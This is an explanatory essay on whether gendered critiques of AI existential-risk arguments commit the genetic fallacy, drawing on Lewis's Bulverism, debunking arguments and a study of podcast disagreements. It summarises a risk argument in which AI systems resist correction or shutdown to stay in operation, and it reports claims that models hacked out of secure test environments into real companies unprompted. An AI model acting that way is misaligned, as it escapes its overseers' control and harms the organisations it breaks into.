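# The psychologizing objection to gendered critiques of AI risk arguments

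## What do gendered critiques of AI risk claim, and what is the objection to them?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Warnings about it reached a wide public in the mid-2010s, mostly through famous men such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Some critics think this is not a coincidence. They trace the fear to the anxieties of powerful men, or argue that the machine in the warnings resembles a domineering man, or object that a narrow group has decided which dangers count. These are gendered critiques, meaning criticisms that appeal to the sex, masculinity or social position of the people who make the arguments. The usual answer, called the psychologizing objection, is that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true.

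### The argument for AI existential risk

Versions of the argument differ in detail and in confidence, but most share four steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems much more capable than people at most of the tasks that give people control over their surroundings.
2. These systems will pursue goals, and the goals will differ from what people want.
3. People will lose the ability to correct the systems or switch them off.
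4. The systems will reshape the world for their own ends, and humanity will die out or lose its future for good.

The second step rests on how modern systems are built. Developers train a system by reinforcing the behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They see the behaviour but not what produces it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that an AI that mostly does what its makers want during training may not do so at all once it is smarter. The third step usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with very different final goals have the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to make steel would both do worse at their tasks if someone unplugged them.

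None of the four steps mentions the person making the argument, so a critic who thinks gender is relevant has to say where it affects the argument.

### Crawford, Cross and Kielos-Marçal

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made one such critique in her 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She called the worry raised by Musk and Bostrom, which had by then attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, a distraction. She argued that developers were already building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorize people and choose which advertisements they see, and that this might already be deepening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. The gendered part comes at the end, where Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were "affluent white men", and that perhaps for them the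 biggest threat was an artificial "apex predator". For people who already faced marginalization or bias, she wrote, the threats had arrived. Her "perhaps" marks the claim about what rich men fear as a guess, and her complaint about attention and money would hold even if that guess were wrong.

Katherine Cross went further into the psychology in a 2018 essay on Musk for the magazine *Document*, excerpted at length by Boing Boing. She explains the fear of AI as projection, in which people unknowingly attribute their own traits to something else. Those who prize emotionless logic come to dread counting for almost nothing in another mind's calculations, and those who exploit others come to dread exploitation. "They fear their ethics being turned back on them," she wrote. Cross speaks of "men like Musk", but her explanation rests mainly on capitalism, as does the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's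 similar diagnosis of Silicon Valley. She cites the refusal of Musk's company Tesla to let its workers unionize, and her account would apply equally to a woman who ran Tesla the same way.

Katrine Kielos-Marçal (2024) gives the most concise version of the critique in *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence*, an essay for the British weekly *New Statesman*. The essay is worth reading slowly because its sentences make different claims that need different evidence.

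The title is about power. Someone could accept that men should not control AI whether they think AI is harmless or likely to kill everyone.

The line beneath the title is the famous one: "Existential anxiety about AI is just patriarchy's fear of itself." It has two readings. On the first it names a cause: the anxiety comes from men's unease about the kind of power they hold. On the second it names an object, so that the thing people fear turns out, on inspection, to be patriarchy in a metal suit. The sceptical work is all in the word "just". Without it, the fear could be male in origin and also well founded. With it, nothing else lies behind the anxiety, which can only be right if the four-step argument gives nobody a good reason to worry. The line offers no ground for thinking so. (Editors often write such lines, so the bluntness may not be the author's own.)

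Kielos-Marçal then writes that science fiction has shaped ideas of AI more than ideas of any other technology, and asks, "But whose plots are these?" Her example is the November 2023 interview of Musk by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Musk brought up killer robots, and Sunak took comfort from the fact that the monsters in films he had seen had an off-switch. The anecdote is good evidence that politicians get their picture of the problem from films. It is weaker evidence about the argument itself, because the argument's third step denies that an off-switch can be relied on.

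A later passage, which Anders Thoresson (2024) quoted in a blog post of the same title, changes the argument twice more. Kielos-Marçal first writes that the monsters societies invent show what makes those societies anxious. This again explains the fear, but now attributes it to society as a whole. She then complains that people learn to see technology as an unstoppable force to adapt to or predict, with little say over where it takes them. This point is about which choices people get to consider, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

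### Origin, content and agenda

Three claims run through these texts.

The **origin claim** is that belief in AI risk comes from men's fears or desires. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI research, made this claim outright in the Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege*. Looking back on the alarmed books and articles of the mid-2010s, she wrote that the alarm was caused by the threat AI posed to "privileged white men". If she was right, men with a lot of intellectual status to lose should worry more than other people who know the arguments equally well, and they should worry less if the threat to their status eases. A survey could in principle look for this pattern. McCorduck argued instead that these men had always been the smartest people around, which makes her explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

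The **content claim** is that the argument itself pictures AI as a dominating man. For example, DAME's *The Well Actually* (2023) warned against endless rumination on robots that had learned from "men who fancied themselves kings and captains of industry". The best-known similar claim is the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint about alpha-male machines. The content claim is true only if one of the argument's four steps relies on an assumption that fits domineering men but not capable goal-seeking systems in general, and the conclusion fails without that assumption. Masculine imagery in speeches and on book covers is not enough. Testing the claim therefore requires examining the argument, and the biographies of the people who made it can at most suggest where to start.

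The **agenda claim** is that the social position of the people who define the field shapes which risks and remedies get proposed. Crawford's essay is the clearest example. The claim is true if a field with different people in charge, looking at the same evidence, would have funded different research and asked for different laws. Grant records, appointments and the drafting history of policies can help test this. The probability of catastrophe is not direct evidence either way, because a narrow group might neglect present discrimination and still be right about extinction.

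The claims are independent of one another. Frightened men can come up with a sound argument, and an argument that tacitly assumes AI would behave like a domineering man can persuade women who have no status to defend.

### One chain in a podcast archive

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers a little evidence on how often people make gendered critiques when discussing AI risk. The study tries to identify the exact points on which people disagree about AI, using the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that features many AI researchers and technology entrepreneurs. It was released in December 2025 and later extended to cover episodes up to March 2026. Two language models independently summarized each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI and broke them into chains of reasoning, each with premises, links and a conclusion. A third model compared the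 two versions and selected one. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation.

The models then grouped the chains that tell the same causal story. On existential risk they found 70 such stories, 38 on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic side. Six of them bear on gendered critiques:

| Causal story | Side | Chains | Speakers |
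|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| Complacency and denial delay work on safety | pessimistic | 6 | 6 |
| AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat | optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out concrete concerns | optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | optimistic | 2 | 2 |
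| The discourse stems from male status anxiety | optimistic | 1 | 1 |

The first row is roughly the four-step argument, and the last is the origin claim. According to the origin claim, prominent men in science have often been the smartest people around them, so a smarter AI threatens their status and identity, and this threat moves them to call for the suppression of AI. Their talk of existential risk therefore reflects anxiety, not an objective assessment. The third and fourth rows are close to the content and agenda claims with the gender removed, and both drew more speakers. The second row includes the claim that researchers deny the danger because they find it unsettling, which uses motive to explain the opposite view.

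Truong and colleagues do not name the speaker behind the status-anxiety chain, but it closely matches what McCorduck said in 2019 as a guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Machines Who Think and the Early Days of AI*. Asked about existential threats, she said she called the subject "the male gaze", a term from film criticism for showing the world from a man's point of view. She said Musk and Hawking had always been the smartest men on the block, and now that something smarter might come along, they wanted to "stamp it out before it takes over". She said less about whether the machines might in fact take over, suggesting that we suppose they do have agency and then wait and see. Later in the conversation, she volunteered that she had wanted AI to succeed because she was tired of hearing that intelligence resided in the male cranium.

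A count of one shows that someone who knew the field's founders made the argument in the recorded debate. No count could show whether the argument is right, and this one doesn't show how many people hold it, because Fridman picks his guests and, as the study acknowledges, they are not a random sample of opinion. The count could be low because the critique is rare or because people who favour it are seldom invited; Crawford, Cross and Kielos-Marçal all made theirs in print.

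The study cannot test the origin claim either, because it maps the reasons people give, not their motives for giving them. It does show where the stated arguments diverge. Truong and colleagues traced each dispute to its roots, the underlying disagreements on which the rest depend. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the roots were disagreements over causes or forecasts. When they paired the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one root was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, a question that neither man's motives would help answer.

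### The psychologizing objection

The objection is that explaining why people believe in AI existential risk does not show that the belief is false or unsupported. A critic who offers such an explanation instead of a rebuttal assumes that the belief is mistaken, which is what the critic needed to prove.

C.S. Lewis called this move Bulverism, and logic textbooks treat it as a form of the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false from its origin alone when the origin has no bearing on its truth. The objection plainly applies to the origin claim whenever a critic uses it to dismiss the risk. McCorduck may have been entirely right about her famous contemporaries, but to conclude that there is little to fear, she would need a further premise connecting their anxiety to a mistake.

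The psychologizing objection may not apply to the claim about the content of AI risk arguments. If a critic says that an argument assumes an AI would behave like an alpha male, the right response is to check whether it does, because that assumption would be a fault in the argument. The critic's views about patriarchy are irrelevant, and a defender who dismisses the criticism because of them commits the same fallacy that the objection attributes to critics.

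The objection mostly does not apply to the agenda claim either, because that claim is not about whether the belief is true. The claim becomes open to the objection when it turns into a judgment about the risk itself, often through the word "distraction". A worry distracts from serious problems only if it is less serious than they are. How serious it is depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which the makeup of the field does not settle.

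### The warnings of September 2026

The same pattern of explanation returned when the risk of extinction from AI made headlines in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC7 San Francisco. Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), in *Fortune*, reported that two researchers still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern increased with seniority among employees.

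Some people took all this for a publicity stunt, a reaction that Rebecca Solnit attributed to deep distrust of the industry in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026). Richard Seymour argued similarly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are implying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He traces the warnings to money and self-importance, whereas McCorduck traced them to wounded status. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because the men in McCorduck's account are afraid, and a salesman need not be. Coxon had denied in advance that the warning was marketing, and added that executives tone down for the press the fear they express in private. If that is accurate, it counts against a purely commercial reading, though sincere people are often wrong about the future.

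Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to guess at the executives' motives. Whatever they believe, she wrote, talk of existential risk is a highly convenient way to avoid the known harms of their products, while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She makes an agenda claim based on wealth and power, so the psychologizing objection has little force against it unless her argument relies on the title's claim that the doomsaying is a "distraction".

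In October, Diana Wallens's *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It* (2026) again linked AI risk warnings to patriarchy. It attributes the warnings of the "Tech Bros" to a bundle of seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, which Wallens describes as heir to the white supremacist and patriarchal outlook of twentieth-century eugenics. She grants that individual motives vary. Like the *New Statesman* piece, her essay mixes the origin and agenda claims, but it also challenges the argument itself by asking how machines would end the world and what the first signs were. Wallens holds that the experts cannot answer. Marks had offered a possible answer to the second question a month earlier, when he cited models from several developers that had hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

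## Why is it a fallacy to explain a belief by who holds it?

In his essay "Bulverism", the literary scholar and Christian writer C.S. Lewis illustrates the mistake with an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Ezekiel hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume that he is wrong and then explain his error.

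Mr Bulver is right that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, as Euclid proved. Take a triangle with corners A, B and C, and extend the side BA beyond A to a point D, so that AD is as long as AC. BD is then as long as BA and AC together. Triangle ACD has two equal sides, so its angles at C and D are equal. The angle BCD includes the angle ACD, so it is larger than the angle at D. In any triangle the larger angle faces the longer side, so BD is longer than BC. The proof depends only on lengths and angles, so it holds even if Mrs Bulver is right about her husband and he brings up triangles only because he likes lecturing her.

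Lewis picked an easy case, because a proof settles the matter. The mother's reply would look less silly in a dispute that depends on evidence and forecasts.

Lewis first made the point in a column for the magazine *Time and Tide* on 29 March 1941, and read a longer version to Oxford's Socratic Club on 7 February 1944. (The dates come from his editor Walter Hooper, as cited in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*.) His targets were Freudians and Marxists. In his caricature, Freudians think people admire Elizabeth I because they have a mother-complex, and Marxists think people value freedom because their class profits from it.

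### Discovery and justification

Logicians named the wider mistake, the "genetic fallacy", before Lewis named his version of it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose logic textbook came out in 1934. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes. Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term more loosely to the 1920s or 1930s. His caution seems right, since Mortimer Adler had complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 book review. Klement writes that the term at first covered a specific misuse of scientific method, confusing the logical structure of a theory with its history. Logic textbooks now apply it to beliefs of any kind.

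The usual explanation of the genetic fallacy relies on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, which is how someone actually arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is the reasoning that shows how well the facts support it. The fallacy is to treat a fact about discovery as if it were a fact about justification. For example, the chemist August Kekulé got his idea of the structure of benzene from a dream about a snake eating its own tail, as Word on Fire's *C.S. Lewis, Atheism, and the Genetic Fallacy* (2023) recounts. The dream is part of the context of discovery. The justification is that his ring of carbon atoms explained the number of different compounds chemists could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms, which is why they accepted it.

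Reichenbach may have had a political reason for insisting on this. The Nazis had driven him from his post in Berlin in 1933, and they distinguished "Jewish" from "Aryan" science. Andrew Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted a theory of knowledge on which a scientist's being a Jew had no bearing on the validity of a hypothesis. (By Reichenbach's own lights, this story about his motives is no evidence for or against the distinction.)

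The two contexts can overlap. Ward borrows the example of a driver who hears a clunking noise and comes to believe that the car needs servicing. The noise is both the cause of the belief and good evidence for it. So it is fine to mention where a belief came from, but it is a mistake to treat its origin as settling whether it is true without separately showing that the origin is relevant to its truth.

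### Where the inference breaks

Ward sets out the faulty reasoning with himself as the example:

1. Andy claims that someone closely monitors everything he does.
2. He claims this mainly because he has paranoid schizophrenia, and the belief is a symptom of it.
3. Therefore Andy's claim is false.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Andy's relatives, for example, might know about his illness and keep an eye on him. Then someone is monitoring him, and Ward points out that his illness makes this more likely.

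A critic can make the argument valid by adding the premise that whenever paranoid schizophrenia is the main reason for a claim, the claim is false. But the case of the watchful relatives shows that this premise is false, so the argument still doesn't establish its conclusion. The weaker premise that most such claims are false might be true. The critic would then need evidence about the claims that people with the illness make, and Ward thinks the answer would depend heavily on the details of each case.

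Klement explains why a premise of this kind is so hard to find. It is not enough to show that a belief came from an unreliable process. His example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions more or less at random and so is right about half the time. If a friend's belief turns out to have come from the eight-ball, the friend's word is no longer evidence for it, but that is no reason to think the belief false. Its probability then depends on the other evidence. If the toy predicts that your lottery ticket will win, you should still expect to lose, but only because the odds are against you.

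To show that a belief is false because of its origin, a critic has to show that the process that formed it is what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. He mentions that the philosopher Margaret Crouch considered whether some feminist authors were making this charge against male-biased ways of forming beliefs, and saw serious problems with it.

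### Three errors in one remark

Mrs Bulver's reply is so short that it could contain any of three errors, depending on what she meant.

She may have assumed that her husband was wrong and offered his sex as the explanation, without inferring his error from it. This is Bulverism in the strict sense. Lewis accepted psychological explanations of mistakes, as long as someone had first shown that there was a mistake. The word "just" makes the *New Statesman* line about patriarchy's fear of itself Bulverism of this kind.

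Concluding that a claim must be false because it came from a man is an example of the genetic fallacy. The fallacy doesn't require an insult, or even a particular person to blame. Blog of the APA gives the example of passive smoking. Researchers in Nazi Germany found that smoking harms bystanders, and when Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry drew attention to the precedent. The origin was as bad as the industry said, but there was overwhelming evidence of the harm from other sources.

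On many definitions, the genetic fallacy also includes accepting a belief because the person who holds it is admirable. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it costs her campaign donations. Her courage is admirable, but it does not make her position correct. Similarly, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic makes it more likely that he meant his warning, but he could have been sincere and still misjudged the danger.

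Finally, Mrs Bulver may not have cared about triangles and only wanted to put her husband in his place. In that case her remark is an ad hominem attack, which targets the person instead of the argument. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes evaluating an argument, a matter of logic, from evaluating the person who makes it, a matter of ethics. An attack on a person need not mention the origin of any belief, since she could have called him a bore instead.

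Klement notes that textbooks often classify the genetic fallacy as a form of ad hominem, because people often attack an opponent by describing his motives. The errors are still worth distinguishing, because each calls for a different reply. Someone who has assumed that a claim is false still needs to refute it. Someone who infers from a claim's origin that it is false needs a premise that connects the origin to error, and someone who attacks the speaker is no longer addressing the claim.

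### Lewis's two questions

When people dismiss beliefs as psychologically or ideologically tainted, Lewis asks whether all thoughts are tainted in this way or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue.

If the critic says that all thoughts are tainted and therefore untrue, then Freud's and Marx's theories are untrue too. If the taint need not make a thought untrue, Freud's theory may survive, but so may everything he wanted to dismiss. The remaining answer is that only some thoughts are tainted, which Lewis says every sane person has always believed. The critic then needs a way to tell which ones are. Checking whether a belief matches the thinker's wishes won't work, because no possible universe could contradict everybody's wishes about everything, so some of the things people wish to believe must be true.

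Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, Lewis says, you have to work through the sum yourself. The man's psychology is irrelevant if the arithmetic is right, though it may help explain the mistake if the arithmetic is wrong.

Lewis adds that anyone can explain away an opponent's belief in this way. A sceptic says that the comfortable Victorian parson had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in the next world. A Christian can answer that the modern man has every reason to hope there is no judgment for the morality he rejects. Freud, for example, explained belief in God as a childish wish for a protecting father. Word on Fire describes a reply by the psychologist Paul Vitz, who surveyed the lives of famous atheists, including Freud, and found dead, absent or abusive fathers. Vitz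 then explained atheism in Freud's own terms, as a wish to kill the father. Word on Fire, though on Vitz's side, acknowledges that even if he is right about the fathers, this does not show that God exists.

The reversal shows that a motive for believing something is not evidence of error, since both sides have motives and they cannot both be wrong about whether God exists. This refutes anyone who argues only from motive, but not a critic who applies one standard to both sides and gets different results. Suppose two accountants each want their client's books to look healthy, but only one has a long record of mistakes in the client's favour. It makes sense to trust that one less, even though their motives are the same. So Lewis goes too far when he writes that examining the man's psychological condition can never lead to any conclusion about the balance. If the man did his accounts drunk, that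 is a reason to doubt the total before anyone has redone the sum.

Lewis also concedes more to his opponents than the bank example suggests. He distinguishes reasons, which arise from axioms and inferences, from ordinary causes, and writes that "a belief which can be accounted for entirely in terms of causes is worthless." The Bulverist tries to show that his opponent's belief has only causes. If he succeeded, Lewis would have to agree that the belief was worthless, though it might still happen to be true, as the eight-ball's answer might. Lewis and a careful Freudian therefore differ on a factual question, whether the wish accounts for the whole belief. Pointing out a motive can't settle this, because the man with the bank balance may badly want to be rich and also have added correctly.

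Lewis wrote all this partly in defence of Christianity. It would be Bulverism to hold that against it.

### Dowling on gender criticism

Literary critics, too, have explained what someone wrote by the writer's sex. In *The Gender Fallacy*, a 1995 talk, William Dowling accuses feminist critics of a version of the genetic fallacy. His main example is Ellen Pollak's study of *Eloisa to Abelard*, a 1717 poem in which Alexander Pope speaks as a woman shut away in a convent and longing for her lover. Generations of readers have found Eloisa convincing, but Pollak concluded that the poem was really a voyeuristic male appropriation of female desire.

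Dowling asks readers to imagine that scholars find a document showing that Pope's friend Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, a gifted poet, wrote the poem and left it with him to publish. What Pollak reads as voyeuristic appropriation would presumably then be read as a moving expression of a woman's experience, though not a word of the poem would have changed. Dowling concludes that Pollak's reading rests on a fact about the author that readers could not find in the text.

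Dowling adds a real case. After 1759, the philosopher Denis Diderot and his friends wanted to lure a marquis back to Paris from his estate in Normandy. The marquis had once tried to help a young woman leave a convent, so they sent him heart-rending letters in her name. The marquis believed the letters and replied, and Diderot later turned the material into his novel *La Religieuse*. Dowling treats this as a kind of Turing test that the men passed. It is weak evidence, because it involves only one kind-hearted reader who had no reason to be suspicious.

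Dowling's complaint about what critics made of the episode is stronger. Béatrice Durand reads Diderot's nun as a man in a mask, however credible the character is. Dowling says that on this approach, the more thoroughly Diderot removed traces of his sex, the more male the text turns out to be. He compares this to the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse's argument that God made the world in six days and filled it with fossils suggesting millions of years of development, to test people's faith. If a critic would draw the same conclusion from any text, the text is not evidence for it. Dowling also compares theorists such as Teresa de Lauretis, who answer objections by calling them another form of male domination, to psychoanalysts who attribute any doubt about Freud's theory to denial.

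One weakness of Dowling's swapped-author test is its assumption that a poem means the same thing whoever wrote it. He takes this assumption from the critics W.K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, and many people reject it. The same words can mean something different if the author was joking, for instance. Authorship also matters when readers rely on someone's testimony. A real nun's memoir would be much stronger evidence of how convents treated women than Diderot's novel is. The test works better for arguments whose premises readers can check, because they don't have to take the author's word for anything. Dowling thinks it may be more useful to call the error a category mistake.

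### The origin claim, step by step

McCorduck's explanation of the alarm over AI fits Ward's pattern:

1. Musk, Hawking and other famous men believe that advanced AI may destroy humanity.
2. They believe it mainly because a smarter machine would threaten their status.
3. Therefore the belief is false.

McCorduck never put it this baldly, but anyone who uses her explanation to dismiss the risk needs something like the third step, which does not follow from the other two without another premise. That premise would be that when people fear something mainly because it threatens their status, the danger is usually not real. She offered no evidence for this, and there are obvious counterexamples. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, had as much status to lose to a chess computer as anyone, and IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. If he was anxious about his reputation beforehand, his anxiety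 was not evidence that the machine was weak.

Her explanation even makes part of what she wanted to dismiss slightly more plausible. On her account, the men feel threatened because something smarter than they are might come along. If they are right about that, AI may well reach the level of ability that the argument for existential risk starts from. As with Andy's relatives, what explains the fear also makes the feared outcome more likely. But her explanation gives no reason to think that such machines would have harmful goals or that people would lose control of them.

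Dowling's test gives a similar result. If a woman with no scientific reputation to protect had written the four-step argument, the story about wounded status would no longer apply to its author. But the worry about harmful goals would still rest on how developers train their systems, and a critic would still have to say what is wrong with it.

McCorduck's premises do support a more modest conclusion. If famous men are alarmed mainly because of their status, their alarm gives other people little reason to be alarmed. This matters because much of the public first heard about the risk from these men. Someone who worried about AI only because Hawking did should then worry less, at least until they have looked at the argument.

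## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

Giving Hawking's alarm less weight because he feared for his status is reasoning from the origin of a belief, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Klement notes that philosophers now often accept such reasoning. The history of a belief can bear on whether someone is justified in holding it, and occasionally on whether it is true. Philosophers disagree about how much a critic can establish this way.

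In *Feminist Philosophy and the Genetic Fallacy* (1991), Margaret Crouch argued that philosophers can use the concept of gender without committing the genetic fallacy, though she thought the concept had other problems. In 1993 she published what its title calls a "limited" defence of genetic arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Feminism* lists several male biases that feminists find in philosophy, including supposedly universal claims about human motivation that were more likely to be true of men of the philosopher's own class. A critic who suspects a theory of this bias can clearly legitimately treat the author's sex as a reason to check whether the theory fits women, but only a poor fit would count against the theory.

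### Beliefs as evidence

Klement starts with cases where a belief's origin supports it. Suppose it is 2002 and you feel sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens, but you can't remember how you know. You rarely form beliefs of this sort at random, so the best explanation is that you got it from a newspaper or similar source. Newspapers are reliable about such things, so the belief is probably true, even though the only evidence you started from was that you had it.

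A common argument for taking AI risk seriously works the same way. Many people who know a lot about AI are worried, and the best explanation is that they have noticed something worrying, so there is probably something to worry about. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on that explanation, and a critic can offer a better one. Klement points out that the critic's reply may look just like a textbook genetic fallacy. His example is an argument for historical Christianity from the fact that whole communities came to believe it. A critic can answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform better explains their belief. If the critic is right, the argument fails, though Christianity might still be true.

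McCorduck's story about wounded status can serve as this kind of reply, but only to people who cited the intelligence of the worried men as evidence that the risk is real.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument aims to show that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not track the truth. It usually goes something like this:

1. A person believes a claim because of some influence.
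2. The influence would have led her to believe the claim whether or not it was true.
3. She has no other good grounds for the claim.
4. Therefore, her belief is unjustified.

The conclusion is about her belief, and the claim itself may still be true.

Amia Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, finds the idea that a belief's origin can count against it in the Greek thinker Xenophanes. He remarked that people give the gods human clothes, voices and bodies, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. This seems to count against Greek religion, though Srinivasan points out that the gods might look human anyway. She calls the supposed defect "alethic indifference", meaning that we have no independent reason to expect the cause of the belief, here people's narcissism, to produce true beliefs about the subject. Her belief that she is standing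 in a lecture hall has a better origin, because she can see the hall.

The first premise alone doesn't count against a belief, because a belief's cause can also be evidence for it, as the driver's clunking noise was. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Most of the dispute is about how to treat influences that, unlike the name, have nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

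### Oxford, Harvard and a puppy

The standard example comes from the political philosopher G.A. Cohen. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates sentences true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he seemed to accept it because he had gone to Oxford.

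The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that learning your upbringing shaped your beliefs should not disturb you. If your reasons are good, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to them. Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks this can't be right, because it would let people ignore any evidence that their thinking had gone wrong. If you learn that someone hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not a fact about Maine. Her argument also counts against defenders of AI risk arguments who dismiss every question about their motives as a fallacy.

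White agrees that Cohen has reason to worry, but thinks the reason is only that capable people disagree with him. He imagines a case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students there would reject the distinction. White says Cohen should still worry, but that the worry is still about disagreement, now with hypothetical people. Vavova answers that disagreement is only one way to discover a mistake. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but learning of the brainwashing would still be a reason for doubt.

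Her own account starts from a thought experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email to say that half the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues, which led all of them to find the data compelling. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to see the version without the cues, because that reply assumes the belief in question is true.

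Vavova bases her principle on the difference between knowing that anyone might have been manipulated at some time and learning that there is a 50% chance that you were. The principle is that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should adjust your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led you to it.

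Cohen fails this test on the most natural version of his story. He thought the two schools equally good at training philosophers, but one of them was producing students who were wrong about the distinction, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard rather than Oxford. Vavova also describes a version in which he wouldn't need to worry. Suppose he knew that W.V. Quine, who taught at Harvard, was hugely charismatic, and that A.J. Ayer at Oxford was dull. Cohen could then conclude, without assuming anything about the distinction, that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charisma.

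She rejects a stricter principle, on which you must lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. White had warned that such a demand leads to scepticism about nearly everything, since nobody can show that all their faculties are reliable without using some of them. So the burden falls on whoever raises the doubt. A critic who suggests that the men making AI risk arguments are anxious about their status needs evidence that this is probable, not just possible, and that this sort of anxiety makes people misjudge this sort of question.

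There may also be cases in between. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief gives you reason to investigate further but not to give up the belief. Learning that most of your reasons for worrying about AI came from one circle of friends might be one of these cases.

### Srinivasan's doubts

Srinivasan is more pessimistic about the debunker's chances. She thinks the best option is to appeal to safety, the principle that a belief counts as knowledge only if the method behind it could not easily have led to a false belief. Her example of an unsafe method, from early 2019, is wishful thinking by someone who believes Donald Trump won't be re-elected because they hope he won't. He lost in 2020, but a person who believed it for that reason still didn't know he would lose.

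It is difficult to say what method someone used to form a belief. Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of how she was educated, and that a different education would have given her different views. She replies that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, with help from feminist theory, and never to believe whatever her teachers believed. The critic will say that this description assumes feminism is right. Srinivasan agrees, but thinks the critic's description assumes feminism is wrong. She sees no neutral way to choose between the two descriptions.

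The method behind a belief about AI can also be described in more than one way. McCorduck would say that the famous men's method was to fear whatever might outshine them. The men would presumably say that they thought about what a very capable machine would do. I think Srinivasan is right that there is no general rule for choosing between these descriptions, but evidence might help in a particular case. If a man's alarm changes with the evidence about how AI systems behave but not with his own standing, the second description fits him better.

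Srinivasan adds that the debunker's argument could undermine itself, because beliefs about knowledge also have origins. For example, she notes that philosophers are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years.

The debunker can still make the modest point that people who keep a belief after learning how they came by it have to regard themselves as lucky in their history. Srinivasan sees nothing wrong with this in principle. She was lucky enough to be born after Darwin, unlike the theologian William Paley, and that is partly why she knows that the appearance of design in nature is misleading.

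She also thinks that many critics who trace the history of an idea want to know what the idea does and whose power it protects, and aren't trying to show that anyone lacks knowledge. For example, the historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights has helped to legitimate Western intervention while inequality grew, and he can argue this without denying that people have rights. A critic could likewise argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies without taking any view on whether extinction is likely. This would be an agenda claim, and it wouldn't need a debunking argument.

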